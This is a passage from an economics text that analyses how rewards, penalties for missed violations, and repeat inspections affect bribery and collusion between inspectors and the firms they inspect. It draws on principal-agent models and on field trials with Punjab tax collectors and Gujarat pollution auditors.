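Other arguments for tolerating bribery don't depend on effort. In 1996, Kofman and Lawarrée made one based on the cost of rewarding people who would have been honest anyway, using a model where the principal cannot tell whether the auditor is honest. In the earlier example based on Tirole's model, preventing bribery meant paying the supervisor 20 for each proof of a low cost, which brought the average bill to 92. If nine supervisors in ten would hand over the proof for nothing, the principal can pay no reward, let the tenth be bribed, and lower the average bill to 85.6. Tolerance is cheaper in this example whenever more than half of the supervisors are honest. This result requires the proof to turn up without any effort, because an honest inspector on a flat salary would not search for it.

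The other argument concerns supervisors who make mistakes. *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang 2021; a different Che) models a principal who wants two workers to work hard and a supervisor who either observes them accurately or gets a random signal. If the supervisor is accurate with probability 0.6, the signal is wrong 30 percent of the time. When both workers have worked, it indicates 10 percent of the time that both shirked. The contract gives both workers good reason to work, so the principal can be sure that this signal is a mistake, and punishing them for it would only weaken their incentives. The principal does better to let the supervisor and the workers agree on a more favorable report, and pays the workers as if the signal had been good.

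Che and colleagues find that this beats the collusion-proof contract when the supervisor is moderately accurate. If the supervisor is very accurate, the principal does better to prevent collusion, and if the supervisor is very inaccurate, the principal does better not to hire one. The advantage disappears when there is only one worker, so it does not help with an inspector at a single factory. It also requires the principal to already know that the bad report is false, and a state that needs an inspector to find hidden pipes does not know this.

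Khalil and colleagues make the argument, mentioned earlier, for tolerating some bribery to prevent extortion. In their model, the reward needed to stop a supervisor from taking bribes also gives her a reason to hide proof that the agent worked hard, unless he pays her. They find that the principal should never allow extortion, whereas a bribe at least acts as a penalty for shirking and so preserves part of the incentive to work.

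### Deterrence without information

An inspector who searches in the hope of a bribe may still deter some factories from dumping, because paying her 100 hurts a factory as much as paying a fine of 100. But the state learns nothing from her reports. She suppresses everything she finds, so s = 1 in the formula for the chance of a violation after a null report, and that chance stays at q (0.5 in the baseline) however hard she searches.

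The supervisor may still deter some dumping, which helps a state that only wants less waste in the river. But her reports don't help a state decide where people can safely swim, because a stretch where she reports finding nothing is no safer than one that nobody has inspected. The state can't use her reports to confirm that she deters dumping either.

Deterrence also cannot prevent violations that the factory does not know about, such as a cracked tank under the yard. If a supervisor looking for a bribe finds the crack, she tells the factory instead of the state. The factory may repair the tank, or it may decide that bribing her is cheaper.

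### Tax collectors in Punjab

The best field evidence on rewards and bribes together comes from a trial with property tax collectors in Punjab, Pakistan. In *Tax Farming Redux*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken worked with the provincial government to assign bonuses by public lottery across the whole urban property tax department. The department divides the province into 482 areas, called circles, each staffed by an inspector, a clerk and a constable. Over two fiscal years, 218 circles received bonuses.

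On average, each team shared 30 percent of the revenue it collected above a benchmark based on past revenue, and many collectors at least doubled their salaries. One scheme rewarded revenue alone. A second added or took away up to three quarters of a base salary, depending on how satisfied taxpayers were and how accurately the team had assessed their properties. In a third, a committee of senior officials ranked the teams.

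After two years, the circles with bonuses collected about 10 percent more than the others. Their revenue had grown by about 41 percent, compared with 28 percent in the control group. The scheme that rewarded only revenue worked best, raising collections of current-year tax by about 16 percent, against 8 percent for the scheme that also rewarded satisfaction and accuracy. The committee scheme raised them by 4 percent, which could have been chance. The revenue-only bonuses brought the government 35 to 51 percent more than they cost.

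Bribes went up too. Khan and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 properties and asked respondents about the going rate for a property like theirs, since few people would answer questions about their own payments. In the bonus circles the reported rate was 594 rupees (about 32 percent) higher. That estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, the loosest of the usual thresholds. The evidence that people paid bribes more often is somewhat stronger.

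The extra revenue and the higher bribes came from different people. Most taxpayers paid no more tax than before but reported higher bribes. The extra revenue came from a small number of properties that collectors had newly added to the tax rolls or revalued, about 180 per circle with bonuses compared with 97 in the control group. These properties were mostly valuable, and their owners did not report the higher bribes. Their official valuations matched the survey team's independent measurements, while the typical property's official value was about 19 percent too low.

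Khan and colleagues explain this with a model of bargaining between a collector and a taxpayer. A deal survives as long as the tax it saves is greater than the collector's lost bonus plus the burden of risk and guilt that cheating puts on them both. Where that burden was already heavy, the bonus was enough to end the deal, and the taxpayer paid the proper tax. Everywhere else, the bonus led to a larger bribe. One would expect this when the reward is too small, since each member of the team received only about 10 rupees of every extra 100 collected, while a taxpayer who evaded saved the whole 100.

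The rise in bribes also suggests that taxpayers had some bargaining power. In Motta's model, where the inspector takes the whole gain, a bonus doesn't change the size of the bribe because she is already charging as much as the taxpayer will pay. Bribes can rise with the bonus only if taxpayers had been keeping part of the gain, as in the baseline example, where a reward of 40 raised the bribe from 50 to 75.

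In that example the reward also made the inspector search harder, but there was little sign of this in Punjab. Inspectors in the bonus circles reported working about the same hours, with more time in the office and less in the field. The trial began in mid-2011, and more than half of the "new" properties they added dated from before that year. Many were rented out, which is hard to see from the street. Khan and colleagues conclude that the collectors probably knew about these properties all along, had been using the information to extract bribes, and passed some of it to the government only when the government started paying for it.

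So the trial is good evidence of what happens to information that officials gather while bribery is common. It doesn't show that the hope of bribes led them to gather it, since a collector who walks the same streets every week would learn who has built what even without that hope. The researchers did not vary penalties for bribe-taking, although they suggest combining bonuses with audits and direct penalties. They also suggest paying bonuses for short periods when the government most needs to learn what its officials know, such as during a general revaluation of property.

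### Inspectors in the laboratory

In the laboratory, researchers can observe how much supervisors search. Lowen and Samuel (2012), in *Bribery and Endogenous Monitoring Effort*, turned Mookherjee and Png's model into a game in which some participants played owners of firms that had broken a regulation and others played inspectors. Inspectors could spend money on searching to raise their chance of finding evidence, and could take a bribe before or after they searched. They consistently asked for smaller bribes than the theory predicted, and they searched less than would have earned them the most money.

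Both findings weaken the case for bribery as a motive to search. In the baseline, an inspector who asks for 60 when she could get 100 has reason to search at only 0.24 instead of 0.4, and the participants searched less than would have paid best. The theory assumes that an inspector demands the most the factory will pay and then searches exactly as much as that bribe justifies. People who feel awkward about demanding a bribe, or fear a refusal, will give the state less deterrence than the models predict.

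Legal rewards seem to get people to search. *Fines as enforcers' rewards or as a transfer to society at large?* (Baumann, Bienenstock and colleagues, 2022) compared a game in which enforcers kept the fines with one in which the money went to society at large. More enforcers were willing to pay for a chance of detecting offenders when they kept the fines. Potential offenders were also more easily deterred in that game, even with the same chance of detection and size of fine. The increase in enforcement was largest among people with low scores on a test of morality. If the same is true of real inspectors, rewards may work best on those who would be most willing to sell what they find, which makes it more important that the reward exceeds the factory's bribe.

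## Paying the supervisor not to look

A factory that expects to bribe its inspector can pay her before she starts, so that both avoid a search whose result they would have hidden anyway. Motta gives the example of Serbian customs officers who took bribes from travellers and did not check their belongings.

A supervisor who takes a bribe after searching leaves something for an investigator to discover, such as a laboratory result in a drawer. If she is paid before the search not to look, there is no such result, and her report that she found nothing is true.

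### The price of an unsearched factory

Suppose the state pays the inspector a reward of 80, which in the baseline model makes her refuse any bribe to hide evidence she has already found. The factory doesn't know whether it is in violation, because a tank under its yard may be cracked. Its managers and the state both put the chance at 0.5.

At this reward, a search leaves her 8 better off on average, after its cost of 8, and finds a violation in one factory out of five. The factory therefore expects to lose 20 from a search and will pay up to 20 to avoid it. A payment of 20 is worth 16 to her, twice the 8 she gives up by not searching. Any payment between 10 and 20 leaves both of them better off.

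Once she has found a violation, she has already spent the effort of searching, so she only compares the reward of 80 with a bribe worth 80. If they make the deal before the search, she also saves that effort, and its value is the 8 that the two of them gain.

To prevent the early deal, the state has to make searching worth at least as much to her as the factory's payment:

qpR − E(p) ≥ k·qpF

She chooses her effort so that 100p = qR. Multiplying both sides by p/2 gives 50p² = qpR/2. The left side is her search cost and the right side is half her average income from rewards, so searching always uses up half of what she earns. The condition becomes

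qpR/2 ≥ k·qpF, or R ≥ 2kF

The reward therefore has to reach 160, twice the amount that stops her from suppressing evidence. At 160 she searches at 0.8, which is worth 32 to her. A payment equal to the factory's expected loss of 40 is also worth 32 to her.

The factor of two comes from the shape of the cost curve. If her cost rose with the cube of p, searching would use up only a third of her income, and a reward of 120 would be enough. If it rose with p to the power 1.5, searching would use up two thirds, and the state would need to offer 240, because an inspector who keeps less of her income after costs will accept a smaller bribe.

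Raising the reward from 80 to 160 doubles the number of violations found, but it raises the state's average cost per factory from 16 to 64. The state that values each reported violation at 240 would otherwise pay 120. Now it has to pay 160, which lowers its average net gain per factory from 36 to 32. The reward is also above 125, so the inspector and a clean factory can profit by staging a violation.

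Even a reward of 160 prevents only deals in which she does no searching at all. Suppose she offers to search at 0.4 instead of 0.8. Her own gain from searching falls by 8, from 32 to 24. The factory's expected loss falls by 20, from 40 to 20, so it could pay her up to 20, which is worth 16 to her. The 8 she loses and the 16 she could gain are the same for every reward between 80 and 200, so no reward in that range prevents her from taking money to search less.

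In every early deal, however, searching is worth as much to her after she is paid as it was before, and the factory has only her promise not to search. Motta simply assumes that the agreement is enforceable. In practice, a factory can easily see whether she turns up but would find it harder to tell how carefully she searched, so a deal for no search is probably easier to enforce than a deal for a partial one.

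### Which kind of collusion the principal can ignore

In *Two types of collusion in a model of hierarchical agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) found that the principal can ignore early deals when supervision is cheap and likely to produce information, the same condition that lets it ignore the supervisor's effort. Otherwise, the principal has to widen the gap between the supervisor's pay for evidence and her pay for an empty report.

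The cost and reliability of a search matter in a variation on the baseline where the supervisor searches either fully or not at all. To prevent an early deal, the reward then has to cover kF plus the cost of a search divided by the chance that it finds something. If a search costs her 2 and finds nine violations in ten, the state needs a reward of about 84, slightly more than the 80 that stops suppression. If it costs her 20 and finds four in ten, the state needs 180. The extra amount is always above zero in this version, but it can be zero in Bac and Kucuksenel's model, because a contract that prevents later deals may already prevent early ones.

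Bac and Küçükşenel's 2005 working paper, *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, reported that the principal can ignore either kind of collusion, depending on the parameters. In the baseline, the state can ignore suppression once it has prevented early deals, because a reward of 160 is more than enough to make the supervisor report what she finds.

In a master's thesis that builds on this work, Açıkgöz finds that preventing one kind of deal does not automatically prevent the other. In the earlier example, where the worker's hard work succeeds half the time, the employer prevents suppression by paying the worker 25 unless the supervisor proves that output was low, and paying the supervisor 25 for each such proof. Suppose that inspecting costs the supervisor 5.

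If both do their jobs, the worker earns 15 on average and spends 10 on effort, while the supervisor earns 10 and spends 5, so together they are 10 better off. If they agree that he won't work and she won't check, the report is empty and he collects 25 without working. Together they are then 15 better off than if they had both done their jobs, although neither could gain from hiding proof once she had it.

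The employer can remove this gain by raising the supervisor's average pay from 10 to 25, which raises the whole wage bill from 25 to 40. The division of the 25 between the two kinds of proof also matters. Suppose the supervisor gets 62.5 for each proof of high output and nothing for proof of low output. Her average pay is still 25, so an early deal isn't profitable. But proof of low output is worthless to her, and the worker will pay her to hide it. The employer therefore also has to pay at least 25 for proof of low output. The baseline inspector can find only one kind of evidence, so a single reward of 160 prevents both suppression and a deal for no search.

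Açıkgöz also finds that an employer who has prevented every kind of deal between the supervisor and the worker can rely on the supervisor to inspect. The worker is better off when the supervisor doesn't inspect, so if the two of them can't gain by stopping together, even when she shares in his savings, she can't gain by stopping alone. In the example, she earns 25 on average for an inspection that costs her 5.

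A third possible deal raises the employer's costs further. When inspecting is expensive, the employer may prefer to pay the supervisor to stay at home and then give the worker his pay for an empty report. A worker who expects this has no reason to work. To make its promise to inspect believable, the employer has to raise the worker's pay for an empty report, which makes skipping the inspection more expensive. If inspecting costs 30, that pay has to rise from 25 to 50, and the total wage bill doubles from 45 to 90.

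Even so, Açıkgöz finds that no strategy is cheaper for the employer than preventing every kind of deal. But the model assumes the employer wants hard work at any cost. An employer with a limited budget might decide a supervisor at twice the price isn't worth hiring.

### When a larger reward invites the deal

*Preemptive collusion among corruptible law enforcers* (Samuel, 2009) shows that raising the supervisor's reward discourages deals after the search but can encourage deals before it.

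The same thing happens in the baseline. Suppose her samples go straight to a state laboratory, so she cannot hide what she finds and can only sell a promise not to look.

| Reward R | Search effort p without a deal | Most the factory will pay | Value of that payment to her | Value of searching to her | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
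| 80 | 0.4 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 120 | 0.6 | 30 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 160 | 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 32 | 0 |

With no reward, the factory has no need to pay the supervisor, because she wouldn't look anyway. As the reward rises to 80, the amount the factory would pay to avoid a search grows faster than the amount she would need to skip it, so the deal becomes more attractive. Above 80, her price grows faster and the deal becomes less attractive, but it remains worthwhile until the reward reaches 160.

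Samuel concludes that privatising law enforcement can always eliminate bribery after the search but cannot eliminate deals made before it. In the baseline, a private inspector who keeps the whole fine gets a reward of 100. She would never sell a finding, since a bribe of 100 is worth only 80 to her. But searching is worth only 12.5 to her, and the factory will pay up to 25 to avoid a search. A bribe of 25 is worth 20 to her, so she accepts a bribe not to search.

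Motta reaches a similar conclusion about privatisation by a different route. In Motta's tax model, raising the inspector's share of the money she recovers has no effect on whether an early deal pays. Suppose the tax rate and fine are 30 percent each, the search cost is the same as in the earlier example, and a taxpayer has an income of 500. If the inspector keeps five sixths of what she recovers, he hides 100 on average. She searches at 0.5, earns 25 on average and spends 12.5 on effort. If she keeps everything, he hides only 83, and she again earns 25 and spends 12.5. Because he hides less when her share rises, her gain from searching stays the same, and she will accept the same payment as before not to search.

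The deal is worth far more than that to the taxpayer. If nobody is going to check, he hides all 500 and saves 150 in tax. Suppose the authorities discover one deal in ten. When they do, he must pay the tax plus a penalty of 30 percent of the hidden income, and she must pay a penalty of 40 percent of it. Discovery costs the two of them 50 on average. After covering the 12.5 that she gives up, they have 87.5 to divide, whether her share is five sixths or the whole amount. Her 40 percent penalty and a share of five sixths were enough to end bribery after the search.

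Heavier penalties do work. Each time the state raises the inspector's penalty by 100 percent of the hidden income, the gain from the deal falls by 50, and it disappears when the penalty reaches 215 percent. This is why Motta prefers penalties to bonuses when the deal comes before the search. A penalty can weaken an inspector's reason to search if she hopes to sell what she finds, but not if she has already been paid not to search.

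In the baseline, the penalty for collusion is also much more effective against early deals than against suppression. The last column of the table shows the penalty that would stop the deal at each reward, which is never more than 8. A penalty of 8 also stops her from selling part of her search, but it lowers the reward needed to prevent suppression only from 80 to 72. A reward of 72 with a penalty of 8 therefore prevents both kinds of collusion. Without a penalty, the state would need a reward of 160 to stop her from selling the whole search.

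This result depends on the state catching early deals often enough. Mishra and Samuel (2017), in *Preemptive bribery and incomplete information*, point out that if nobody has gathered hard evidence, none can leak later and help convict the firm and the supervisor. Motta assumes that the authorities are equally likely to discover either kind of deal. An expected penalty of 8 requires a punishment as bad as losing 400 if the state catches one early deal in fifty, and as bad as losing 8,000 if it catches one in a thousand.

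Bac and Kucuksenel recommend a larger reward for evidence, while Motta finds that a larger reward has no effect. The results differ because only Motta's agent controls what the supervisor is looking for. Bac and Kucuksenel's supervisor looks for evidence of the agent's productivity, and in the Tirole model they extend, chance determines how easy the agent's task is. A larger reward therefore raises the supervisor's income from searching. Motta's agent is a taxpayer who decides how much to hide, and he hides less when the supervisor has more to gain from finding it.

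The baseline is closer to Bac and Kucuksenel, because the factory cannot remove a cracked tank that it doesn't know about. A large enough reward therefore works in the baseline, up to the limit that staged violations set. Motta claims more broadly in the introduction that any policy meant to increase search may make early deals more likely. The table supports this for rewards below 80, but Motta's own model does not, since search in that model stays at 0.5 whatever the bonus.

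Early deals save the cost of searching, so neither Samuel nor Motta concludes that the state should always prevent them. In the baseline with a reward of 80, a search costs the inspector 8 and finds one violation for every five factories, so each finding takes 40 worth of effort. If a reported violation is worth less than 40 to society, the deal wastes less than the search would have.

### When the factory knows what it is hiding

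So far, the inspector has learned nothing from the factory's offer, because the managers know no more than she does. Managers who knew their factory was clean would not pay to avoid a search, so an offer from informed managers suggests that they have something to hide.

Suppose the reward is 100 and the inspector expects guilty factories to keep quiet. A factory that knows it is dumping and says nothing faces a search at 0.5 and expects to lose 50. If it makes an offer, she concludes there is something to find. She could then search until she was certain to find it, which would be worth 50 to her, so she won't accept less than 62.5. The factory does better to say nothing. At a reward of 80, silence and an offer both cost it 40, and at any higher reward silence costs less. A reward just above 80 is therefore enough to stop a factory that knows it is guilty from making an offer, while one that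 doesn't know will keep making offers until the reward reaches 160.

Mishra and Samuel model a supervisor who can see that a firm pollutes, but must make an effort to learn whether its waste is high or low. If the firm's offer reveals nothing that helps her collect evidence, some firms, and possibly all, always bribe her early. In the equilibrium that Mishra and Samuel consider most plausible, high-waste firms always avoid prosecution by bribing her, while low-waste firms sometimes face prosecution. If knowing the firm's type does help her collect evidence, early bribery can disappear.

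Motta also considers an inspector who doesn't know what the taxpayer earns. The inspector sets a single price for not looking, and only taxpayers with incomes above a certain level pay it, since they have the most to hide. She then inspects the smaller evaders. In both models, the early deals that survive tend to protect the worst offenders, so the state cannot assume that the violations it misses are like the ones it finds.

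### Advance warning

Inspectors can also make a visit without searching fully. Cont's *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information* cites Melville Dalton's study of industrial managers, which found that safety and health inspectors usually telephoned before a visit to avoid seeing unsafe conditions they would feel obliged to report. They apparently avoided trouble this way without hiding evidence. Dalton mentions no payment in this remark. The inspectors were shirking if all they gained was an easier day, but the phone call was closer to a side deal if the plant's goodwill was worth something to them.

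The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Florida State Health Care Administration Official Sentenced* (2017) describes an employee of the state agency that licenses nursing homes and other care facilities. From at least 2007 until June 2015, she took cash bribes from facility owners and their go-betweens for confidential information, including the dates of unannounced inspections. She knew they could use this information to falsify medical paperwork and temporarily fix problems before the inspectors arrived. A judge sentenced her to 57 months in prison.

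The prices appear in an investigator's affidavit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2017). One go-between told investigators that each piece of information cost $300, and that two buyers working with a nursing-home owner paid $3,000 for each inspection schedule. By that account, only a tenth of the buyers' money reached the official, a deal efficiency of about 0.1, yet the deals continued. Investigators learned about the sales through interviews while investigating the owner for health care fraud.

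The official who sold the inspection dates managed documents and tracked schedules, while other employees made the visits. An honest inspector could therefore search hard and still find fewer violations than she should have. Paying her more for each violation would not have stopped the sale of dates, because the official selling them would not have lost any of that pay.

Preventing bribes may also increase demand for tip-offs. *Anti‐Corruption Policies for Surprise Inspections*, a paper on firms that pay an informant for a warning, finds that discouraging bribes to inspectors has this effect. Suppose a factory caught dumping can settle with the inspector for a bribe of 50. If the state stops the bribery, being caught costs the factory 100, so a warning that lets it hide the evidence is worth twice as much if the level of search stays the same. The paper concludes that the best policy will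 sometimes target only tip-offs, even when the state could eliminate bribery.

In *Announced vs. surprise inspections with tipping-off*, Dechenaux and Samuel (2014) study a supervisor who chooses how hard to inspect and can also warn the firm for a bribe. The regulator may have to carry out fewer inspections to eliminate the bribery. In one of their examples, eliminating tip-offs can reduce firms' compliance unless the regulator also raises the supervisor's wage.

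## Penalties for missed violations and repeat inspections

A null report sometimes turns out to be wrong. For example, fish die downstream of the factory, or a former employee talks to a newspaper, and the state learns of a waste pipe that its inspector did not report. The state may never find out whether she missed the pipe or took a bribe to ignore it, but it can punish her for the wrong report in either case. This gives her a reason to search and to turn down bribes.

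### One penalty for both failures

Let M be the penalty for a miss, which is what the inspector loses if her null report proves wrong, and let d be the chance that this happens when there was something to find. If she searches with effort p, her average gain is

qpR − q(1 − p)dM − E(p)

The middle term is what she expects to lose over violations that she didn't find. Searching harder now avoids penalties as well as earning rewards, so she keeps adding effort until

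E′(p) = q(R + dM)

Now suppose she has found the pipe and the factory offers her money. If she keeps quiet, she gives up R and risks M, so she refuses every offer if

R + dM ≥ kF

A penalty that costs her 80 on average therefore has the same effect as a reward of 80. Suppose the state pays no reward and one missed violation in ten comes to light. In the baseline, where kF is 80, M then has to be 800 to stop suppression. To stop deals made before the search, R + dM has to reach 2kF, just as the reward alone had to when there was no penalty, so M has to be 1,600.

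The table compares an inspector who never takes bribes with one who will hide any violation she finds for a large enough bribe. It leaves out deals made before the search.

| Penalty M | Average loss from a miss, dM | Search by the honest inspector | Search by the corrupt inspector | Violations the corrupt inspector reports in 100 factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 400 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
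| 800 | 80 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 1,600 | 160 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 40 |

The corrupt inspector searches at 0.4 until the penalty for a missed violation reaches 800, and then starts reporting. A penalty for collusion made her search less, because she could avoid it by finding no violations to take bribes for. She can't avoid the penalty for a miss that way, since she risks it whether she overlooked the pipe or agreed to ignore it. It is also easier to enforce, because the state only has to show that the pipe was there, not prove that something changed hands.

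If the factory also loses 100 when the pipe is discovered later, it will pay only 90 to hide the pipe, so the penalties needed fall slightly, to 720 and 1,440.

### What the inspector can afford to lose

The penalty also falls on inspectors who did what the state wanted. With the penalty M at 800, an honest inspector searches at 0.4 and misses thirty of the fifty violations in a hundred factories. Three of the missed violations are later discovered, and she pays 2,400. The penalties and the cost of searching leave her 32 worse off per factory, so she will refuse the work unless the state also pays her a flat fee of at least 32 per factory.

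The penalty is cheaper for the state than a reward. The state pays out 32 per factory and gets 24 back in penalties, so the search costs it 8, compared with 16 under a reward of 80. The inspector no longer earns more than the cost of her effort. But the state saves this money only if she can pay 800 for a single miss.

If limited liability caps her loss at 200, the state has to add the reward shown in the last two columns of the table.

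| Chance of discovery d | M needed to stop suppression | M needed to stop deals before the search | Reward needed to stop suppression if M is 200 | Reward needed to stop deals before the search if M is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 78 | 158 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | 60 | 140 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 400 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

When missed violations are rarely discovered, even the largest penalty she can pay has little effect, and the state must again rely on rewards. At d = 0.1, it needs a reward of 140 to stop early deals, which is above the 125 at which she can profit from staging a violation. At d = 0.4, a reward of 80 is enough. The penalty gives her no reason to stage a violation, so when discovery is likely enough, the state can use it to keep the reward below 125.

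Limited liability also affects who applies. Suppose the state sets a fee of 32 and a penalty of 800, but an inspector has only 200 to lose. She searches at 0.1 and comes out 22.5 ahead per factory, even if she never takes a bribe. An inspector who could pay the full 800 only breaks even. The contract is therefore most attractive to inspectors with little to lose, and it has the least control over them.

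### Slow discovery and arguments over blame

Violations can take years to surface, and the inspector may have retired by then. If she treats a loss a year from now as 10 percent smaller than the same loss today, a penalty seven years away deters her about half as much as an immediate one, and the penalty needed to stop suppression rises from 800 to about 1,670.

The average chance of discovery can also be misleading, because the inspector's effort depends on it but her decision to hide a violation depends on that violation's own chance of discovery. Suppose that half of all violations are leaks, which come to light one time in five, and the other half are buried drums, which never do. The average is still 0.1. With M at 800, she reports every leak she finds, because hiding one would cost her 160 on average, and she takes a bribe to hide every drum. She searches harder than before, at 0.6,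 but fifteen of the thirty violations she finds stay hidden.

A pipe that the state discovers in June may not have been there when the inspector visited in March. If she can argue successfully half the time that the factory laid it after her visit, the effective value of d halves and M has to double to compensate. The state could reject all such arguments, but she would then pay penalties for some violations that she could not have found. That risk gives her no extra reason to search, and it raises the fee she needs to accept the work.

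### Reporting too much

An inspector who is afraid of missing a violation can only search harder when reports require hard evidence, but she can also raise an alarm when soft information is allowed. In the baseline, after she searches at 0.4 and finds nothing, the chance of a violation is still 0.375. If a miss costs her 80 on average, a null report has an expected cost of 30. If she can write "possible contamination" without anyone being able to disprove it, she will write it about every factory, and the state will learn nothing. To prevent this, raising an alarm after an empty search must also cost her at least 30 on average.

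Something similar may have happened with credit ratings, which are judgments about how likely a borrower is to repay. Many observers partly blamed inflated ratings for the financial crisis, and in 2010 Congress greatly increased the rating agencies' liability (Dimitrov, Tang and Palia, 2014). *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, the paper by Dimitrov and colleagues, found no evidence that corporate bond ratings became more accurate. The agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the agencies were protecting their reputations.

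This caution also hurt some borrowers. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) estimates that firms with low ratings, which had the most to fear from another downgrade, cut their borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated firms.

### Watching for laziness or for bribes

A state can punish missed violations without knowing the reason for them, but it might still want to know. In *On the Hidden Costs of Monitoring Corruption or Effort*, Krajčová (2010) asks whether a principal should watch for laziness or bribery if it can watch for only one. The question came from a Czech debate about putting cameras and GPS in police cars.

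In the model, an officer works for two periods. Hard work catches more offenders only when the officer is lucky and there are plenty to catch. An officer who has worked hard and been lucky can hand in the fines or keep part of them as bribes. Some officers would never take bribes, and others will if they gain from it. The employer sees only how much money comes in, so a low total may be due to laziness, bad luck or bribery. The employer can fire the officer after the first period.

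Suppose that half of all days are lucky, that hard work costs the officer 20, and that the bribes available on a lucky day are worth 100. The employer wants hard work and no bribes in both periods. Using Krajčová's equations:

| What the employer watches for | Pay for two good results | Pay for one good result | Average pay of the first officer | Average bill including any replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
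| Nothing | 170 | 70 | 60 | 85 |
| Bribery, with an expected fine of 20 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Laziness | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Monitoring officers for bribery lowers the employer's costs because fines deter some of the bribery that wages previously had to deter. Monitoring them for laziness raises costs, because an officer who worked hard and took a bribe passes a test for laziness. If the test is good enough, the employer will want to keep officers who pass it despite poor results, since many of them are honest and were just unlucky. The employer can then no longer credibly threaten to fire everyone with a poor result, so taking bribes becomes safer and wages have to rise to deter it.

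Firing everyone with a poor result resembles the penalty for a miss, because in both cases the employer acts on the result without asking for the reason. In Krajčová's model, learning part of the reason weakens the threat of firing. This finding holds only if bribes are worth more to officers on average than avoiding hard work, and if the test for laziness catches a larger share of lazy officers than the share of days that are lucky. The model also leaves out bribes paid to keep officers from looking for violations. An officer who takes money to stay at the station leaves no pocketed fines to find, so a check on effort might be a better way to catch them.

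### Checking the inspector's work

The state can raise d by sending a second inspector to some of the factories. Suppose she visits one in five and finds 80 percent of the violations there. Together with the one violation in ten that surfaces anyway, this raises d from 0.1 to about 0.24. The penalty needed to stop suppression falls from 800 to about 330, and the penalty needed to stop early deals falls from 1,600 to about 660.

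But the second inspector can shirk or take bribes too. The state could pay her for each violation that the first inspector missed, but the better the first inspector, the less there is left to find. If the first searched at 0.4, the second needs a reward of about 213 to search at 0.8. If the first searched at 0.8, she needs 480. It's easier if her task is something the state can specify and check, such as taking the same sample at the same outlet. (Another way to raise d is to plant violations whose location the state already knows.)

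### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has tried repeat inspections on a large scale. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. A private auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends the readings to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. Everyone involved thought the audits were unreliable, despite strict formal safeguards. The regulator could strip auditors of their certificates for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

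Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a new system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new rules, while the rest carried on as before.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, at the same spots and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew their readings might be repeated, but during the first year nobody told them of any consequence for a bad result.

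In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000. This avoided much of the difficulty with limited liability, because inaccurate auditors received a smaller fee instead of having to pay a fine. Even the smallest fee was higher than the average under the old system, and more auditors wanted to take part than the trial could use.

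The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. For particulate matter (soot and dust) in chimneys, auditors reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. In the repeat readings, only 19 percent were in that band and 59 percent were above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant as complying.

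The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 percent, but auditors working under them still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit. Duflo and colleagues also found the improvement when they compared reports from the same audit firm working under both systems at once, so better auditors joining the trial cannot explain it.

Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, gives the reduction as 28 percent. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed because nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest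 plants. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of its responses to readings up to one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth about $7,300.

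### Skipped measurements or favours to clients

The old system's false readings could have come from laziness, collusion or both. Prices suggest that auditors often skipped the measurements. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of a proper audit at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, at around 40,000 rupees, well above what plants were paying. The repeat inspectors also found more very low particulate readings than the auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors had overstated pollution at the cleanest plants. A plant gains nothing from that, so the auditors had probably written down a safe number without measuring.

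On the other hand, the errors mostly favoured the plants, which could switch to a more lenient auditor. The shirking may also have been part of the collusion. If a plant and an auditor agree on a report's contents before the inspection, the auditor can skip the measurements and share the savings with the plant through a low price. Some plants may also have fooled honest auditors. Audits were scheduled in advance, so a plant could run its filters on the day, whereas the repeat inspectors arrived unannounced.

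The trial can't separate these explanations, because the new rules acted on all of them except the advance notice. The higher fee covered the cost of the measurements, random assignment stopped plants from choosing lenient auditors, and the repeat readings could give an auditor a bad score whatever the reason for the error. As the formula for the missed-violation penalty would suggest, the regulator got better reports without needing to know which problem it had fixed. The trial offers less guidance to a government that wants to copy only part of the package.

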